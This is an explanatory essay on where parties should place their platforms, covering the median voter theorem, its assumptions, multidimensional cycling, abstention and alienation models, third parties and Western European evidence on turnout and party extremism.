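# Base or median: where should a party place its platform to win elections?

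## Why does the classic argument send both parties to the median voter?

In a two-party election, each party offers a platform, the policies it promises to carry out if it wins. Political scientists usually picture platforms as points on a line from left to right, with each voter at the point she likes best. A party trying to win can stay close to its base, the people who support it whenever they vote. Or it can move towards the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side of her, and towards swing voters, who might choose either party and many of whom have views near the middle.

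Campaign professionals have tended to focus on swing voters. A 2016 Brookings chapter on these voters ranks Americans by how strongly they prefer one presidential candidate to the other, with firm Democrats towards −100 and undecided people around zero. It explains that campaigns put much of their effort into the people around zero and take those near the two ends for granted. Americans are again arguing over whether this is the right strategy. *How is voting (not) like buying a hot dog?*, a short essay from April 2025, describes a renewed debate about whether the Democratic Party should move towards the centre.

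In the theory behind the centrist advice, both parties move to the median voter and end up with the same platform, a process political scientists call convergence. The theory combines work by the economists Harold Hotelling (1929), Duncan Black (1948) and Anthony Downs (1957).

### Hotelling's shops

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, asked where two shops would open on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Customers pay to carry their goods home, so at equal prices they buy at the nearer shop. If one shop is already open, the newcomer does best right beside it, on the side with more street, because it is then the nearer shop for every customer on that side. Shops at one quarter and three quarters of the way along would leave nobody more than a quarter of the street from a shop, but competition draws them together. Hotelling saw the same tendency toward similarity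 in cider, shoes, churches and American politics.

Hotelling's political example was the tariff. The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had drifted to almost the same position as the Republicans. He wrote that they "need have no fear of fanatical free-traders", since those voters would still prefer the Democrats to the Republicans, while supporting a high tariff would bring in money and votes from people in between. Most of the later dispute is about his assumption that the base would vote for the party "anyhow".

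In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed that Hotelling's principle of minimum differentiation is invalid as he derived it, because when two shops stand side by side, either can take all of the other's trade with a small price cut. The argument still holds in the political version, where parties compete on position alone.

### Why both platforms end at 0.5

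Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and everyone votes for the nearer party. Party A stands at 0.3 and party B at 0.6. The midpoint between them is 0.45, so the 45% of voters to its left choose A and B wins with the other 55%.

Now A moves to 0.5 while B stays where it is. The halfway point becomes 0.55, and A wins by 55 to 45. A's platform has moved by 0.2 and the halfway point by 0.1, so A gains a tenth of the electorate from B. A's most left-wing voters are worse off. A voter at 0.1 used to be 0.2 away from A and is now 0.4 away, but she still votes for A because B is 0.5 away.

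B's best reply is to move to 0.5 too. Every voter is then indifferent, and the model splits them evenly. At 0.49 or 0.51, B would get 49.5% and lose. The same holds for A, so neither party gains by moving alone. Game theorists call such a pair of platforms an equilibrium.

Parties that want as many votes as possible, not merely a win, also end up at the median, but in more steps. If B is at 0.6, A gets the most votes by standing just to the left of B, and at 0.59 it takes 59.5%. B then moves to 0.58 and takes 58.5%, A moves to 0.57, and so on. The textbook chapter *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* calls this "leapfrogging". It stops at 0.5, because a party that moved past a rival there would get less than half the vote.

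Nothing here depends on an even spread. Let *m* be the median voter's position in any electorate, with some voters close to it on both sides. If one party stands at *m* and the other stands to its right, everyone at or to the left of *m* is nearer to the party at *m*. That is already half the electorate, and the voters just to the right of *m* make it a majority. So a party at *m* beats a rival anywhere else. It follows that no other pair of platforms can last:

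- If both parties stand away from *m*, at least one of them is losing or tied, and that party could win outright by going to *m*.
- If only one stands at *m*, the other is losing, and could force a tie by joining it.

Miller argues in *Party Competition for Votes* (2004) that if both parties took the median voter's position, voters would not care much who won, elections would be very close, and power would change hands often without much change in policy.

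### What Black proved and what Downs added

Black's result does not involve parties, though textbooks often combine it with Downs's under the name "median voter theorem". Vlek's *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on Black's 1948 paper, describes a committee that votes on every pair of motions and adopts the one, if any, that wins a simple majority against each of the others. Theorists call that motion a Condorcet winner.

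Black assumed that the motions lie along one line, such as the size of a budget, and that each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that she has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes a motion less the further away it is. Under those conditions the median member's favourite wins. She and everyone who wants a larger budget than she does are a majority, and they will vote for her favourite over any smaller budget, just as she and everyone who wants a smaller one will vote for it over any larger budget.

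The median argument can fail even on one line if voters' preferences are not single-peaked. For example, three committee members might be choosing between a low, medium and high budget for schools. The first ranks the budgets low, medium, high, from best to worst. The second ranks them medium, high, low. The third wants excellent state schools or, failing that, low taxes and private schooling, so he ranks them high, low, medium. Low then beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats high, and high beats low, so every budget loses to another.

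Black limited his analysis to committees. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (1991), he later described his theory as an account of which voting procedure picks the option that members rank highest on average. Aldrich's *Duncan Black* (2023) recounts that he hoped to build a general theory of politics on the theorem but did not complete it.

Black showed that the median position would beat any other in a straight vote, and Downs explained why parties would adopt it. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), a party is a team of people who seek office only for the income, prestige and power that come with it, and who "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes". Such parties choose whatever position wins, which in a two-party contest is the median. Downs's explanation is a claim about how politicians behave, so it can be wrong even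 though Black's theorem is true.

### A voter who switches counts twice

Campaigners often defend the centre with arithmetic that doesn't require placing voters on a left-right line. A party wins when it gets more votes than its rival. A voter who switches from the rival raises the party's margin by two, because the party gains a vote and the rival loses one. A supporter who turns out instead of staying home raises it by one. Likewise, a supporter who stays home lowers the margin by one, and a supporter who switches to the rival lowers it by two. A campaign therefore has to mobilise two base voters to match one persuaded swing voter, as HuffPost's *Whither the Midterm Swing Voter* points out.

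If a move wins *s* voters from the rival and leads *k* supporters to stay home, the party's margin changes by 2*s* − *k*. In the example, A's move to 0.5 won over 10% of the electorate and turned a margin of −10 points into +10. If some of A's voters on the left had stayed home in response, the move would still have improved A's margin as long as they made up less than 20% of the electorate, and A would still have won as long as they made up less than 10%.

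The rule gives the value of one voter of each kind, but the total also depends on how many of each there are. HuffPost started from figures in which nearly five Democrats had stayed home for each one who had switched party. At that ratio, the stay-at-homes are worth nearly five votes of margin for every two from the switchers. When the article counted only possible midterm voters, the ratio fell below two to one, so the switchers were worth more. For Republicans, the ratio was about one to one.

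In Florida contests for the House, the Senate and governor, however, Hill's *Changing votes or changing voters?* estimates that changes in who turned out accounted for 8.6 points of the change in party vote shares on average, and swing voters for 4.1. Because these are points of vote share, they already include the extra weight of a vote switch. They do not show that platforms brought the voters out, and Hill argues that the turnout effect should depend on which side spends more on its campaign.

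### What the proof assumes

Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen assumptions behind the standard result. Mellacher, a later commentator, complains that Downs's book mentions some of them only in the middle of the analysis, and finds the 1957 article clearer. The result depends mostly on seven of the fifteen.

| Assumption | Its job in the proof | What can happen without it |
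|---|---|---|
| One dimension | Gives "median" and "between" a meaning | Every platform may lose to some other |
| Single-peaked preferences | Puts everyone on the far side of the median from a rival behind the median platform | Majorities can go in circles, as with the school budget |
| Two parties | Leaves voters only one alternative to the rival | With both parties at 0.5, a newcomer at 0.51 takes 49.5% and wins, because the other two split the rest |
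| Everyone votes | Lets a party move inwards without losing anyone at its own end | Lost supporters may outweigh the swing voters it gains |
| Credible promises | Makes voters judge a party by its new position | Voters go on placing it near its old one |
| Known opinions | Tells the parties where the median is, and tells voters where the parties are | Parties that disagree about the median settle in different places |
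| Parties want only to win | Guarantees that a losing party will move | A party may take a worse chance of winning for the sake of a policy it prefers |

A party gains less from moving toward the median if voters doubt the move. Suppose A announces a move from 0.3 to 0.5, but voters believe only half of it and place A at 0.4. With B at 0.6, the midpoint between the parties is 0.5, and they tie. If voters had fully believed the move, A would have won by ten points. A party can try to make a move credible by binding itself to it. The textbook chapter cites the British Labour Party, which signalled a move in the 1990s by adopting the Conservatives' spending plans and promising to leave income tax unchanged.

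Parties do not fully converge in practice. Grofman points to American states with one senator from each party, where both answer to the same voters but can have very different voting records. He concludes that nearly any breach of the classic argument's assumptions is likely to leave some distance between the parties. He accepts that there is a pull towards the centre, but thinks other forces partly or largely offset it.

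Showing that a party gains by moving towards its opponent takes fewer assumptions than showing that both parties end up at the median. In the worked example, A gained by moving towards B whatever B's motives were, and A did not need to know exactly where the median was. But the gain did depend on voters believing the move and on A's base turning out. A strategist who tells one party to moderate is relying on those two conditions far more than on any prediction that both parties will meet at 0.5.

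### More than one issue

Suppose now that voters care about both economic policy, scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and law and order, scored from 0 (libertarian) to 1 (authoritarian). The electorate has three equal blocs. The left bloc's ideal is (0, 0), the right bloc's is (1, 0), and an authoritarian bloc with middling economic views has its ideal at (0.5, 1). Each bloc votes for the platform nearer its ideal. The table gives the distance from each bloc to three possible platforms.

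| Platform | Left bloc | Right bloc | Authoritarian bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y at (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Z at (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

X is the median position on each issue taken separately. It loses to Y, which is nearer to both the left and the authoritarian blocs. Y loses to Z, which the right and authoritarian blocs prefer. Z loses to X, which the left and right blocs prefer.

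Any platform can be beaten. The three lines that each join two of the blocs' ideal points form a triangle, and no single point lies on all three, so every platform is off at least one of them. A rival who starts from that platform and moves slightly toward the line, at a right angle to it, is nearer to both of the blocs it joins. Those two blocs make up two thirds of the electorate.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters prefer nearer platforms and no platform is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from any platform to any other, including ones that hardly anyone likes. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a wider class of preferences. A platform is unbeatable if voters are balanced around it in every direction, but few real electorates are likely to be balanced this way. When no platform is unbeatable, the party that commits last has the advantage. Downs had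 already remarked that this is usually the opposition, since a government has to act on each issue as it comes up.

Even when issues are yes-or-no questions, there may be no platform that beats all others. Halberstadt (2024), in *Why our politicians aren't Median*, gives an example with five voters and three measures. Two voters oppose all three measures, and each of the other three supports a different pair. Every measure therefore has two supporters and three opponents, so a party following polls on each measure would reject them all. Yet a platform with all three measures beats that empty platform by three votes to two, because three voters agree with it on two of the three measures. The full platform then loses three to two to a platform with any two of the measures. That platform loses by the same score to one with only one of its two measures, which in turn loses to the empty platform.

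This should probably worry a party less than McKelvey's theorem suggests. Theorists now expect competition to keep parties inside a fairly small region called the uncovered set. Platform A covers platform B if A beats B and every platform that beats A also beats B, so a party has no good reason to offer B. The textbook chapter places the uncovered set around the point that is the median on each issue separately. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that under certain conditions no platform can beat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Ordinary elections require much less than 64%, but the result still limits how badly a central platform can lose. In Grofman's summary of data on party manifestos, parties neither move at random nor converge on the centre. When there are several issues, a party can also campaign on the ones where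 most voters already agree with it instead of changing its platform.

### Downs on staying apart

Downs's article gives several reasons against convergence, though his name is now associated with it. He argued that voters cannot follow every policy, so they use a party's ideology as a shortcut, and a party that suddenly abandons its ideology convinces them that it is unreliable. For the same reason, he did not allow parties on his line to leap over one another. In his book, as the textbook chapter reports, he also valued responsibility, by which he meant that a party's policies in one period should be consistent with what it did or said in the one before. Parties also have a reason to differentiate themselves, as sellers do with their products, because identical ideologies would give voters little reason to go to the polls.

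Downs also thought the distribution of voters mattered. On his scale from 0 to 100, parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50 if most voters are bunched in the middle. If voters are bunched at the two ends, the parties move outwards instead. This differs from the proof above, which works for any distribution, because Downs let extremists stay home when they saw no significant difference between the parties.

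Moving to the center may gain a party little when few voters are there. Suppose 45% of voters lie between 0 and 0.2, another 45% between 0.8 and 1, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly in between. Parties at 0.2 and 0.8 tie. If the left party moves to 0.5, halfway to its rival, the boundary moves to 0.65 and the party wins 52.5% of the vote, provided that everyone turns out. That is a gain of 2.5 points, or 5 points of margin under the two-for-one rule. If just over one in nine of its own supporters stay home, it loses this gain. In the evenly spread electorate, nearly half of them would have had to stay home to cancel the gain from moving from 0.3 to 0.5.

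## What changes when voters can stay home?

Whether a party gains by moving to the centre depends partly on how many of its supporters then stay home. A voter may abstain out of indifference, because the parties are so alike that she hardly cares which wins, or out of alienation, because even the nearer party is too far from her own views.

Suppose the parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7. A voter at 0.5 is equally far from both, so she may stay home from indifference even though neither is far away. A voter at 0 prefers the party at 0.3, but she may stay home from alienation if she feels that even that party is too far from her. If both parties move to 0.5, every voter has a reason to be indifferent, and the voter at 0 has more reason to be alienated because the nearest party is now 0.5 away.

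Hinich and Ordeshook (1969), in *Abstentions and equilibrium in the electoral process*, added abstention to the spatial theory of elections that Downs had made popular. Hinich (1978), in *Some evidence on non-voting models in the spatial theory of electoral competition*, later explained that they had wanted to express ideas from social psychology mathematically. According to the 1969 paper, parties do not necessarily diverge even if voters are easily alienated and their opinions form two peaks, and there may be no equilibrium.

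The evidence on whether platforms keep people at home is mixed. Research by the political scientist Toni Rodon on 197 European national elections, described in Stanford News, found that centrists abstained more when the parties did not differ much. This is consistent with people abstaining because they are indifferent between the parties. But Weisberg and Grofman found in *Candidate Evaluations and Turnout* that very few Americans stayed home in the 1976 presidential election because of what they thought of the candidates.

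### When does a voter bother to vote?

*Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) first considers voters who abstain only out of indifference. Each voter has a cost of voting, such as the time it takes, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. She votes for the nearer party if it is closer than the other by at least her cost, and otherwise stays home.

For example, suppose party A is at 0.3 and party B is at 0.8. A voter at 0.4 is 0.1 from A and 0.4 from B. The difference is 0.3, so she votes for A if her cost of voting is 0.3 or less. A voter at 0.55 is halfway between the parties and stays home unless voting costs her nothing. The difference is 0.5 for a voter at 0.3 and for everyone further left, because moving left takes a voter equally further from both parties.

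Voters in this model act as if their own vote would decide the election. In other models, a voter also takes into account how unlikely that is. Wolf and Meir point to one by John Ledyard, in which both candidates adopt the same platform and nobody votes.

Now suppose that voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so are their costs, whatever their views. Let A stand at *c*₁ and B, to its right, at *c*₂, and write *g* for the gap *c*₂ − *c*₁. A's votes come from two groups:

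- **Voters to the left of A.** They make up *c*₁ of the electorate. The difference for each of them is *g*, and a share *g* of them have a cost below that, so A gets *c*₁*g* votes.
- **Voters between A and the midpoint.** They make up *g*/2 of the electorate. The difference falls steadily from *g* at A's platform to zero at the midpoint, so on average a share *g*/2 of them vote, which gives A another *g*²/4.

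A's vote share is therefore *c*₁(*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)²/4. With platforms at 0.3 and 0.8, A gets 21.25% of eligible voters and B gets 16.25%.

As *c*₁ increases, A's vote share changes at the rate (*c*₂ − 3*c*₁)/2. This rate is positive when *c*₁ is below *c*₂/3 and negative above it, so A gets the most votes at *c*₂/3. By symmetry, B gets the most votes when its distance from the right-hand end of the line is a third of A's distance from that end, or 1 − *c*₂ = (1 − *c*₁)/3. Both conditions hold only when A is at 1/4 and B is at 3/4.

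At these platforms, each party gets votes from 18.75% of eligible voters, so turnout is 37.5%. A could also move to the other side of B, but it would get at most about 2% there. So this is an equilibrium for parties that want as many votes as possible, and neither party is at the median.

The platforms are at the quartiles of the electorate, with a quarter of voters further out than each party and half between them. Wolf and Meir prove that if costs are spread evenly, the quartiles are an equilibrium for any symmetric electorate where voters are nowhere more than four times as dense as they are anywhere else. The parties are further apart when more voters are towards the ends, whereas the shape of the electorate made no difference when everyone voted.

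### Most votes or the biggest margin?

When everyone votes, a party that maximises its votes also maximises its margin, because every vote it gains is one its rival loses. When people can stay home, a party can gain a vote without its rival losing one, so the two goals can differ.

Suppose B stays at 3/4 and A wants to win by as much as possible. Each party gets *g*²/4 votes from the people between them, so the margin depends only on the voters to the left of A and to the right of B. These groups make up *c*₁ and 1 − *c*₂ of the electorate, and a share *g* of each group votes. A's margin is therefore (*c*₂ − *c*₁)(*c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1). With B at 3/4, this is (3/4 − *c*₁)(*c*₁ − 1/4), which is largest when A is at 1/2.

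When A moves from 1/4 to 1/2, its share of eligible voters falls from 18.75% to about 14.1%. B's share falls further, from 18.75% to about 7.8%, because B's supporters now see less difference between the parties and fewer of them vote. A goes from a tie to a 6.25-point win. By the same calculation, A's margin is largest at 1/2 wherever B stands.

Vote totals can be misleading. In the previous section's example, with B at 0.6, A turned a loss into a win by moving from 0.3 to 0.5 when everyone voted. The same move still turns a loss into a win when voters can stay home, even though A's votes fall by more than half.

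| A's platform, with B at 0.6 | A's votes | B's votes | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.00% | 20.00% | −8.00 |
| 0.3 | 11.25% | 14.25% | −3.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 4.25% | +1.00 |

Of the three platforms, party A gets the most votes at 0.2 but also loses by the widest margin there. Once people can abstain, a party's own vote total is a poor proxy for winning.

Wolf and Meir study this by letting a party value its own votes minus some fraction *β* of its rival's. If *β* is 0, the party cares only about its own votes, and if *β* is 1, it cares only about its margin over the rival. In the even case, the platforms are at (1 + *β*)/4 and (3 − *β*)/4. At *β* = 0.5 they are at 0.375 and 0.625, and as *β* approaches 1 they both approach the median. Moving inwards takes votes away from the rival, while moving outwards to bring out the party's own base also widens the gap between the platforms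 for the rival's base, which helps the rival.

Wolf and Meir prove that if voters abstain from indifference but not from alienation, and parties care only about the margin, the only equilibrium has both parties at the median. This holds for practically any distribution of voters and voting costs, and if only one party moves away from the median, it will lose. The result strongly supports the centrist advice, because abstention from indifference was supposed to be one of the main problems with it.

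In the model's equilibrium, though, nobody votes, because the parties are identical and voting takes effort. Real people also vote from habit or duty, which the model leaves out. The model is more useful for judging which way a party should move than for forecasting where both parties will end up.

Wolf and Meir suggest that a party might reasonably care about how many votes it gets where votes bring public funding, legitimacy or seats under proportional representation. In a contest for a single office, though, the margin between the candidates decides who wins.

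### Why low turnout alone does not drive parties apart

In Wolf and Meir's model, low turnout does not by itself move parties apart. Suppose half of the voters at every opinion never vote, whatever the parties do. Each party then gets half as many votes from any pair of platforms, so its best platform stays the same. Turnout falls from 37.5% to 18.75%, and vote-seeking parties stay at 1/4 and 3/4.

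Whether a party gains by moving away from its rival depends on how strongly turnout responds. If party A moves slightly outwards, everyone in its base sees a bigger difference between the parties, and some who were staying home now vote. But A's supporters between the two parties see a smaller difference, and A loses some of their votes. The move gains A a lot if many people in its base were close to voting, and very little if almost all of them were going to vote anyway.

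If voters are spread evenly, this trade-off can be calculated exactly. Let *K*(*g*) be the share of A's base that votes when the gap is *g*, and let *k*(*g*) be the rate at which this share rises as the gap widens. A's base is (1 − *g*)/2 of the electorate, so a small step outwards gains votes from the base at the rate *k*(*g*)(1 − *g*)/2. It loses votes in the middle at the rate *K*(*g*)/2. The gain equals the loss when *k*(*g*)/*K*(*g*) = 1/(1 − *g*). The left-hand side is the responsiveness of turnout, or how fast turnout rises relative to its current level.

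The table gives five electorates, all evenly spread from 0 to 1, that differ only in their costs of voting. The parties in each seek votes.

| Share of the base that votes at gap *g* | Rise in base turnout when the gap widens from 0.50 to 0.51 | Equilibrium gap | Equilibrium turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*g* | 1.0% | 0.33 | 51% |
| *g* − *g*²/2 | 1.3% | 0.42 | 27% |
| *g* | 2.0% | 0.50 | 37.5% |
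| *g*/2 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 19% |
| *g*² | 4.0% | 0.67 | 25% |

The gap between the parties grows with responsiveness but has no fixed relation to turnout. In the second electorate, half the voters never vote and many of the rest find voting easy, so they vote even when the parties are fairly similar. Turnout is lower than in the third electorate, yet the parties are closer together.

If Weisberg and Grofman's finding for 1976 is typical, turnout responds only weakly to the candidates, so the pull outwards should be weak too. But a study by Adams, Merrill and Grofman, cited by Wolf and Meir, suggests a stronger pull. They fitted a model with abstention to surveys from five American presidential elections between 1980 and 2000, and found that both candidates stood to gain votes by diverging in each election.

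### What alienation adds

In the model so far, a voter at the far left is as likely to vote for A as a voter whose position is exactly A's platform. Wolf and Meir add alienation. A voter now votes only if the difference between her distances from the two parties is at least her cost of voting plus *α* times her distance from her own party. Here *α* measures how much she minds that distance, and when it is 0 the model is the same as before.

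With *α* = 1 and everything spread evenly, vote-seeking parties stand at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of at the quartiles. Turnout is 60% at A's platform and 40% at the far left end. Nobody between 0.4 and 0.6 votes, because the difference they see between the parties is too small to make up for their distance from the nearer one. Overall turnout is 32%.

The parties move apart because A's most extreme supporters are now the first to stay home. Moving outwards brings A closer to them and also widens the gap between the parties for its whole base. If voters and costs are both evenly spread, the equilibrium gap is (2 + *α*)/(4 + *α*), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as alienation (*α*) grows. Wolf and Meir prove that the gap also rises towards 1 for many other cost distributions, but only for evenly spread voters. In the peaked electorate they tested by computer, the gap grew much more slowly, from 0.238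 at *α* = 2 to 0.250 at *α* = 4.

Without alienation, a wider gap between the parties always raises turnout. With alienation at *α* = 1, turnout rises only until the gap reaches about 0.82, then falls. Vote-seeking parties would stop at 0.6, but primaries or activists might push them to 0.82 or beyond.

Turnout falls both when voting becomes harder and when voters become more alienated. Either change can also push parties apart, so the two are hard to distinguish in national figures. Wolf and Meir suggest looking at who has stopped voting. Turnout should fall among voters of all views if voting has become harder, but most among those far from both parties if alienation has grown.

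### When the median fails a party that wants to win

Alienation also weakens the median result for parties that care only about the margin. With an evenly spread electorate and *α* = 1, any two platforms between 1/3 and 2/3 form an equilibrium and tie. Each party draws a complete cluster of voters around its platform, and people outside the clusters don't vote. The clusters are the same size, so neither party gains by moving within this range.

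The median is one of these equilibria, but it is fragile. If the parties care even slightly about their own votes as well as the margin, they settle at 1/3 and 2/3, as far apart as the range allows.

If voters are not evenly spread, the party whose cluster is in the denser part of the electorate wins. Suppose B is at the median and A stands slightly to its left. In an electorate that is densest at the centre, A's cluster lies in a thinner part than B's, and A loses. If the centre is hollow, meaning that voters are thinner there than on either side, A's cluster lies in a denser part and A wins. So for symmetric electorates, Wolf and Meir get a simple rule:

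- If the electorate peaks at the centre, neither party gains by taking a small step away from the median.
- If the centre is hollow, a small step away wins, so the median is not an equilibrium.

The rule for peaked electorates covers only small steps, so a large jump might still help a party. Wolf and Meir checked one peaked electorate by computer, with *α* = 1, and found that no jump helped.

A party can gain very little by leaving a hollow centre. In one very hollow electorate, with *α* = 1, a party that steps 0.02 away from a rival at the median wins by about two votes for every ten million eligible voters. Larger moves can change the margin more. Every platform in this electorate loses to some other, so at least one party would always want to move. Even the safest platform can lose by about 0.8% of eligible voters.

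Without alienation, meaning that voters stay home when even the nearest party is too far from their views, a party gains nothing by leaving the median, even if few voters are in the centre. A party at the median is the closer choice for at least half the electorate, and its most distant supporters are as likely to vote as its nearest ones. A rival that moves away from the median is the closer choice for less than half and cannot make up the difference through higher turnout.

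Before it leaves the centre, a party that wants to win therefore needs to know whether its supporters are less likely to vote when its platform is far from their views, and whether there are fewer voters at the centre than on either side. Two peaks in opinion don't justify the move without this alienation, and neither does a wide spread of opinion that still peaks in the middle.

### When extreme voters can choose a third party

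An unhappy supporter can also vote for someone else. Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, study abstention and third parties together, in an electorate whose distribution of views has two peaks. Each voter may vote for either main party, vote for a third party or stay home, and the more attractive an option is, the more likely she is to choose it. A main party is more attractive the closer its platform is to her views, and staying home is most attractive when she is equally far from both main parties. Third parties appeal mostly to voters at the two ends of the political spectrum.

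The two main parties try to maximise their votes. Depending on how far apart the two peaks of voter opinion are and how widely voters spread around them, the parties may meet at the centre, stop between the centre and the peaks, or go beyond the peaks and become more extreme than most of their own supporters.

In a simpler version, everybody votes for the nearest party, and third parties at 0 and 1 never move. If A stands at *c*₁, it loses everyone to the left of *c*₁/2 to the third party at 0. When A moves inwards, it gains voters from B at the midpoint between them and loses voters to the third party at *c*₁/2. Both boundaries move half as far as A does, so A gains more voters than it loses if voters are denser at the midpoint than at *c*₁/2.

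If both parties are at 0.5, these boundaries are at 0.5 and 0.25, so a vote-seeking party will leave the centre when voters are denser at 0.25 than at 0.5. Suppose voters form two equal bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under Jones and colleagues' formulas, the parties start to separate when the peaks are about 0.31 apart and move beyond the peaks when the gap reaches about 0.39. Fairly small changes in the electorate can thus take the parties from identical platforms to positions more extreme than their typical supporter's.

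It also matters here whether the parties want the most votes or the largest margin. Taking a voter from the rival adds two to the margin, while attracting someone who would otherwise stay home adds only one. A party that wants the largest margin will therefore leave the centre only if voters are more than twice as dense at 0.25 as at 0.5. With the same bell curves, the peaks would have to be about 0.36 apart instead of 0.31.

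Jones and colleagues also ran their full model on two sets of American data. In a 2017 survey of political opinion, the median voter was at about 0.42, and the model's parties settled at about 0.25 and 0.51. Among Twitter users, the median was at about 0.57, and the parties settled at 0.20 and 0.65.

Both results show that the parties can stay apart even when voters do not form two equal groups, since the survey data did not have two clear peaks. But Jones and colleagues chose the numbers that govern how voters behave because they gave plausible results, and did not estimate them from real votes. Each party in the model also counts only its own votes, not its opponent's, so the left party's position of 0.20, far from the median of 0.57, may gain it votes but make it less likely to win.

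### How far does alienation pull a party?

In Wolf and Meir's model with evenly spread voters, stronger alienation pushes parties towards the ends of the line without limit. *A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026) finds a less extreme effect. It borrows a method from statistical physics, in which particles tend to move to where their energy is lowest, and applies it to parties, which tend to move to where they get the most votes. At every step, a party tries a small random change of platform. It keeps the change if it gains votes and sometimes even if it loses them, though it is less likely to keep a change that loses more votes.

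Voters in this model support the nearest party, but fewer of them turn out the further away it is. A number called *τ* controls how quickly turnout falls with distance. If *τ* is 0, everyone votes, and two parties end up close to the centre.

When supporters are less likely to vote the further their party is from them, the party has a reason to move towards the middle of its own supporters, where it is close to as many of them as possible. If it moves further out, it gets closer to a few extreme supporters but further from all the others. Campbell and Ackland find that abstention pulls a party to the middle of its own supporters, but no further. To get parties more extreme than their average voter, they had to add activists by giving extra weight to people at the extremes.

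Parties can take more extreme positions in Wolf and Meir's model than in Campbell and Ackland's because voters in Wolf and Meir's model also care where the rival party is. A voter who agrees exactly with A's platform has no reason to be alienated, but she is more likely to vote for A if B is far away. In Campbell and Ackland's model, only her distance from A matters, so A gains nothing by moving further from B once it is in the middle of its supporters. How far abstention pushes the parties apart therefore depends on whether people vote because they like their own party's platform or because they dislike the other's.

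Campbell and Ackland find that abstention moves two parties apart in a flat electorate but hardly does so in a strongly peaked one. If *τ* becomes very large, the parties move back together a little. Each can then attract only nearby voters, so they compete less with each other, and there are still more votes near the centre.

Campbell and Ackland also compare average turnout with an index of political polarisation in 85 countries between 1993 and 2020. Countries with lower turnout were more polarised, but the correlation was only −0.22, so turnout accounts for about 5% of the differences in polarisation between countries. This is weak evidence for their model, though they describe it as strong support. Many other things differ between countries, and polarisation might itself affect turnout. Wolf and Meir's model is another reason for caution, because in it the level of turnout does not determine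 how far apart the parties are.

### Evidence from Western Europe

Dreyer and Bauer (2019), in *Does voter polarisation induce party extremism?*, follow the same parties over time, which is a better test. They argue that when voters spread out, a party has more supporters far from the centre, and a moderate platform may alienate them. They expect the party to become more extreme only if these supporters are likely to stay home. If they vote anyway, the party can keep appealing to swing voters.

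Dreyer and Bauer studied 154 parties in eleven Western European countries between 1977 and 2016. They placed each party from left to right using its manifesto, and measured its extremism as its distance from the average party in that country and election, with larger parties counting for more. They measured how widely opinion was spread using Eurobarometer surveys, in which voters placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. Because parties write their manifestos before they know how many people will vote, Dreyer and Bauer used turnout at the previous election to measure voters' readiness to abstain.

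Parties did become more extreme after voters spread out, and the effect was larger where turnout had been low. The typical change in the spread of opinion between two elections was 0.10. After a rise of that size, a party's extremism, on a scale from 0 to 9, changed as follows:

| Turnout at the previous election | Estimated rise in a party's extremism |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.07 |
| 80% | About zero |

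The effect stopped being significant at turnout between 75% and 80%, depending on the statistical model. Average turnout in the data was 79%, so in a typical election there was little or no effect. Even at 60% turnout, the change was small.

Dreyer and Bauer give the example of the Netherlands, where the spread of voters' opinions grew by about the same amount before the elections of 2003 and 2012. Turnout was 79% in 2002, and the parties moved about 6% further apart in 2003. Turnout was 75% in 2010, and the parties moved 17% further apart in 2012. This matches the theory, but it is only two elections, and the difference in turnout was small.

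The main result held up under several statistical methods, including one that compared each party only with itself at other times. However, Dreyer and Bauer found that changes in turnout and in the spread of opinion did not significantly predict how extreme parties were. They suggest that parties may respond only once turnout has fallen far enough.

Dreyer and Bauer's measure of voters' readiness to abstain is also a proxy. Two countries might both have 70% turnout, one because 30% of people never vote and the other because many people decide at each election whether the parties are worth the trouble of voting. In Wolf and Meir's model, the threat of abstention gives parties a reason to move apart only in the second country. Dreyer and Bauer's data cannot separate these cases, so their results are consistent with this threat making parties more extreme but do not show that it does.

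The countries Dreyer and Bauer studied also have several parties, so a supporter who dislikes a moderate platform may be able to vote for a more extreme party instead of staying home. They controlled for the number of parties in each country but did not observe how many votes a party lost to rivals and how many to abstention. A party in a two-party system would need to know this before copying the strategy.

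## Can a party count on its loyal voters after it has moved?

In a two-party system, moving to the centre helps a party win only if most of its base keeps voting for it. Hotelling assumed that the Democrats' free-traders would do so.

Campaigns also have evidence for this belief. If 90% of a party's base turned out for it at each of the last five elections, a strategist may forecast 90% for the next one. But she is using that figure to decide whether the party should move, and it comes from elections in which the party had stayed in place.

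The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of mistake in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He warned that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it to steer events, a principle now called Goodhart's law. The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. Past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas objected that people act partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their behaviour, so statistics from the old policy are a poor guide to the new one's effects. A base voter's habit of turning out is likewise a response to the platforms her party has offered so far.

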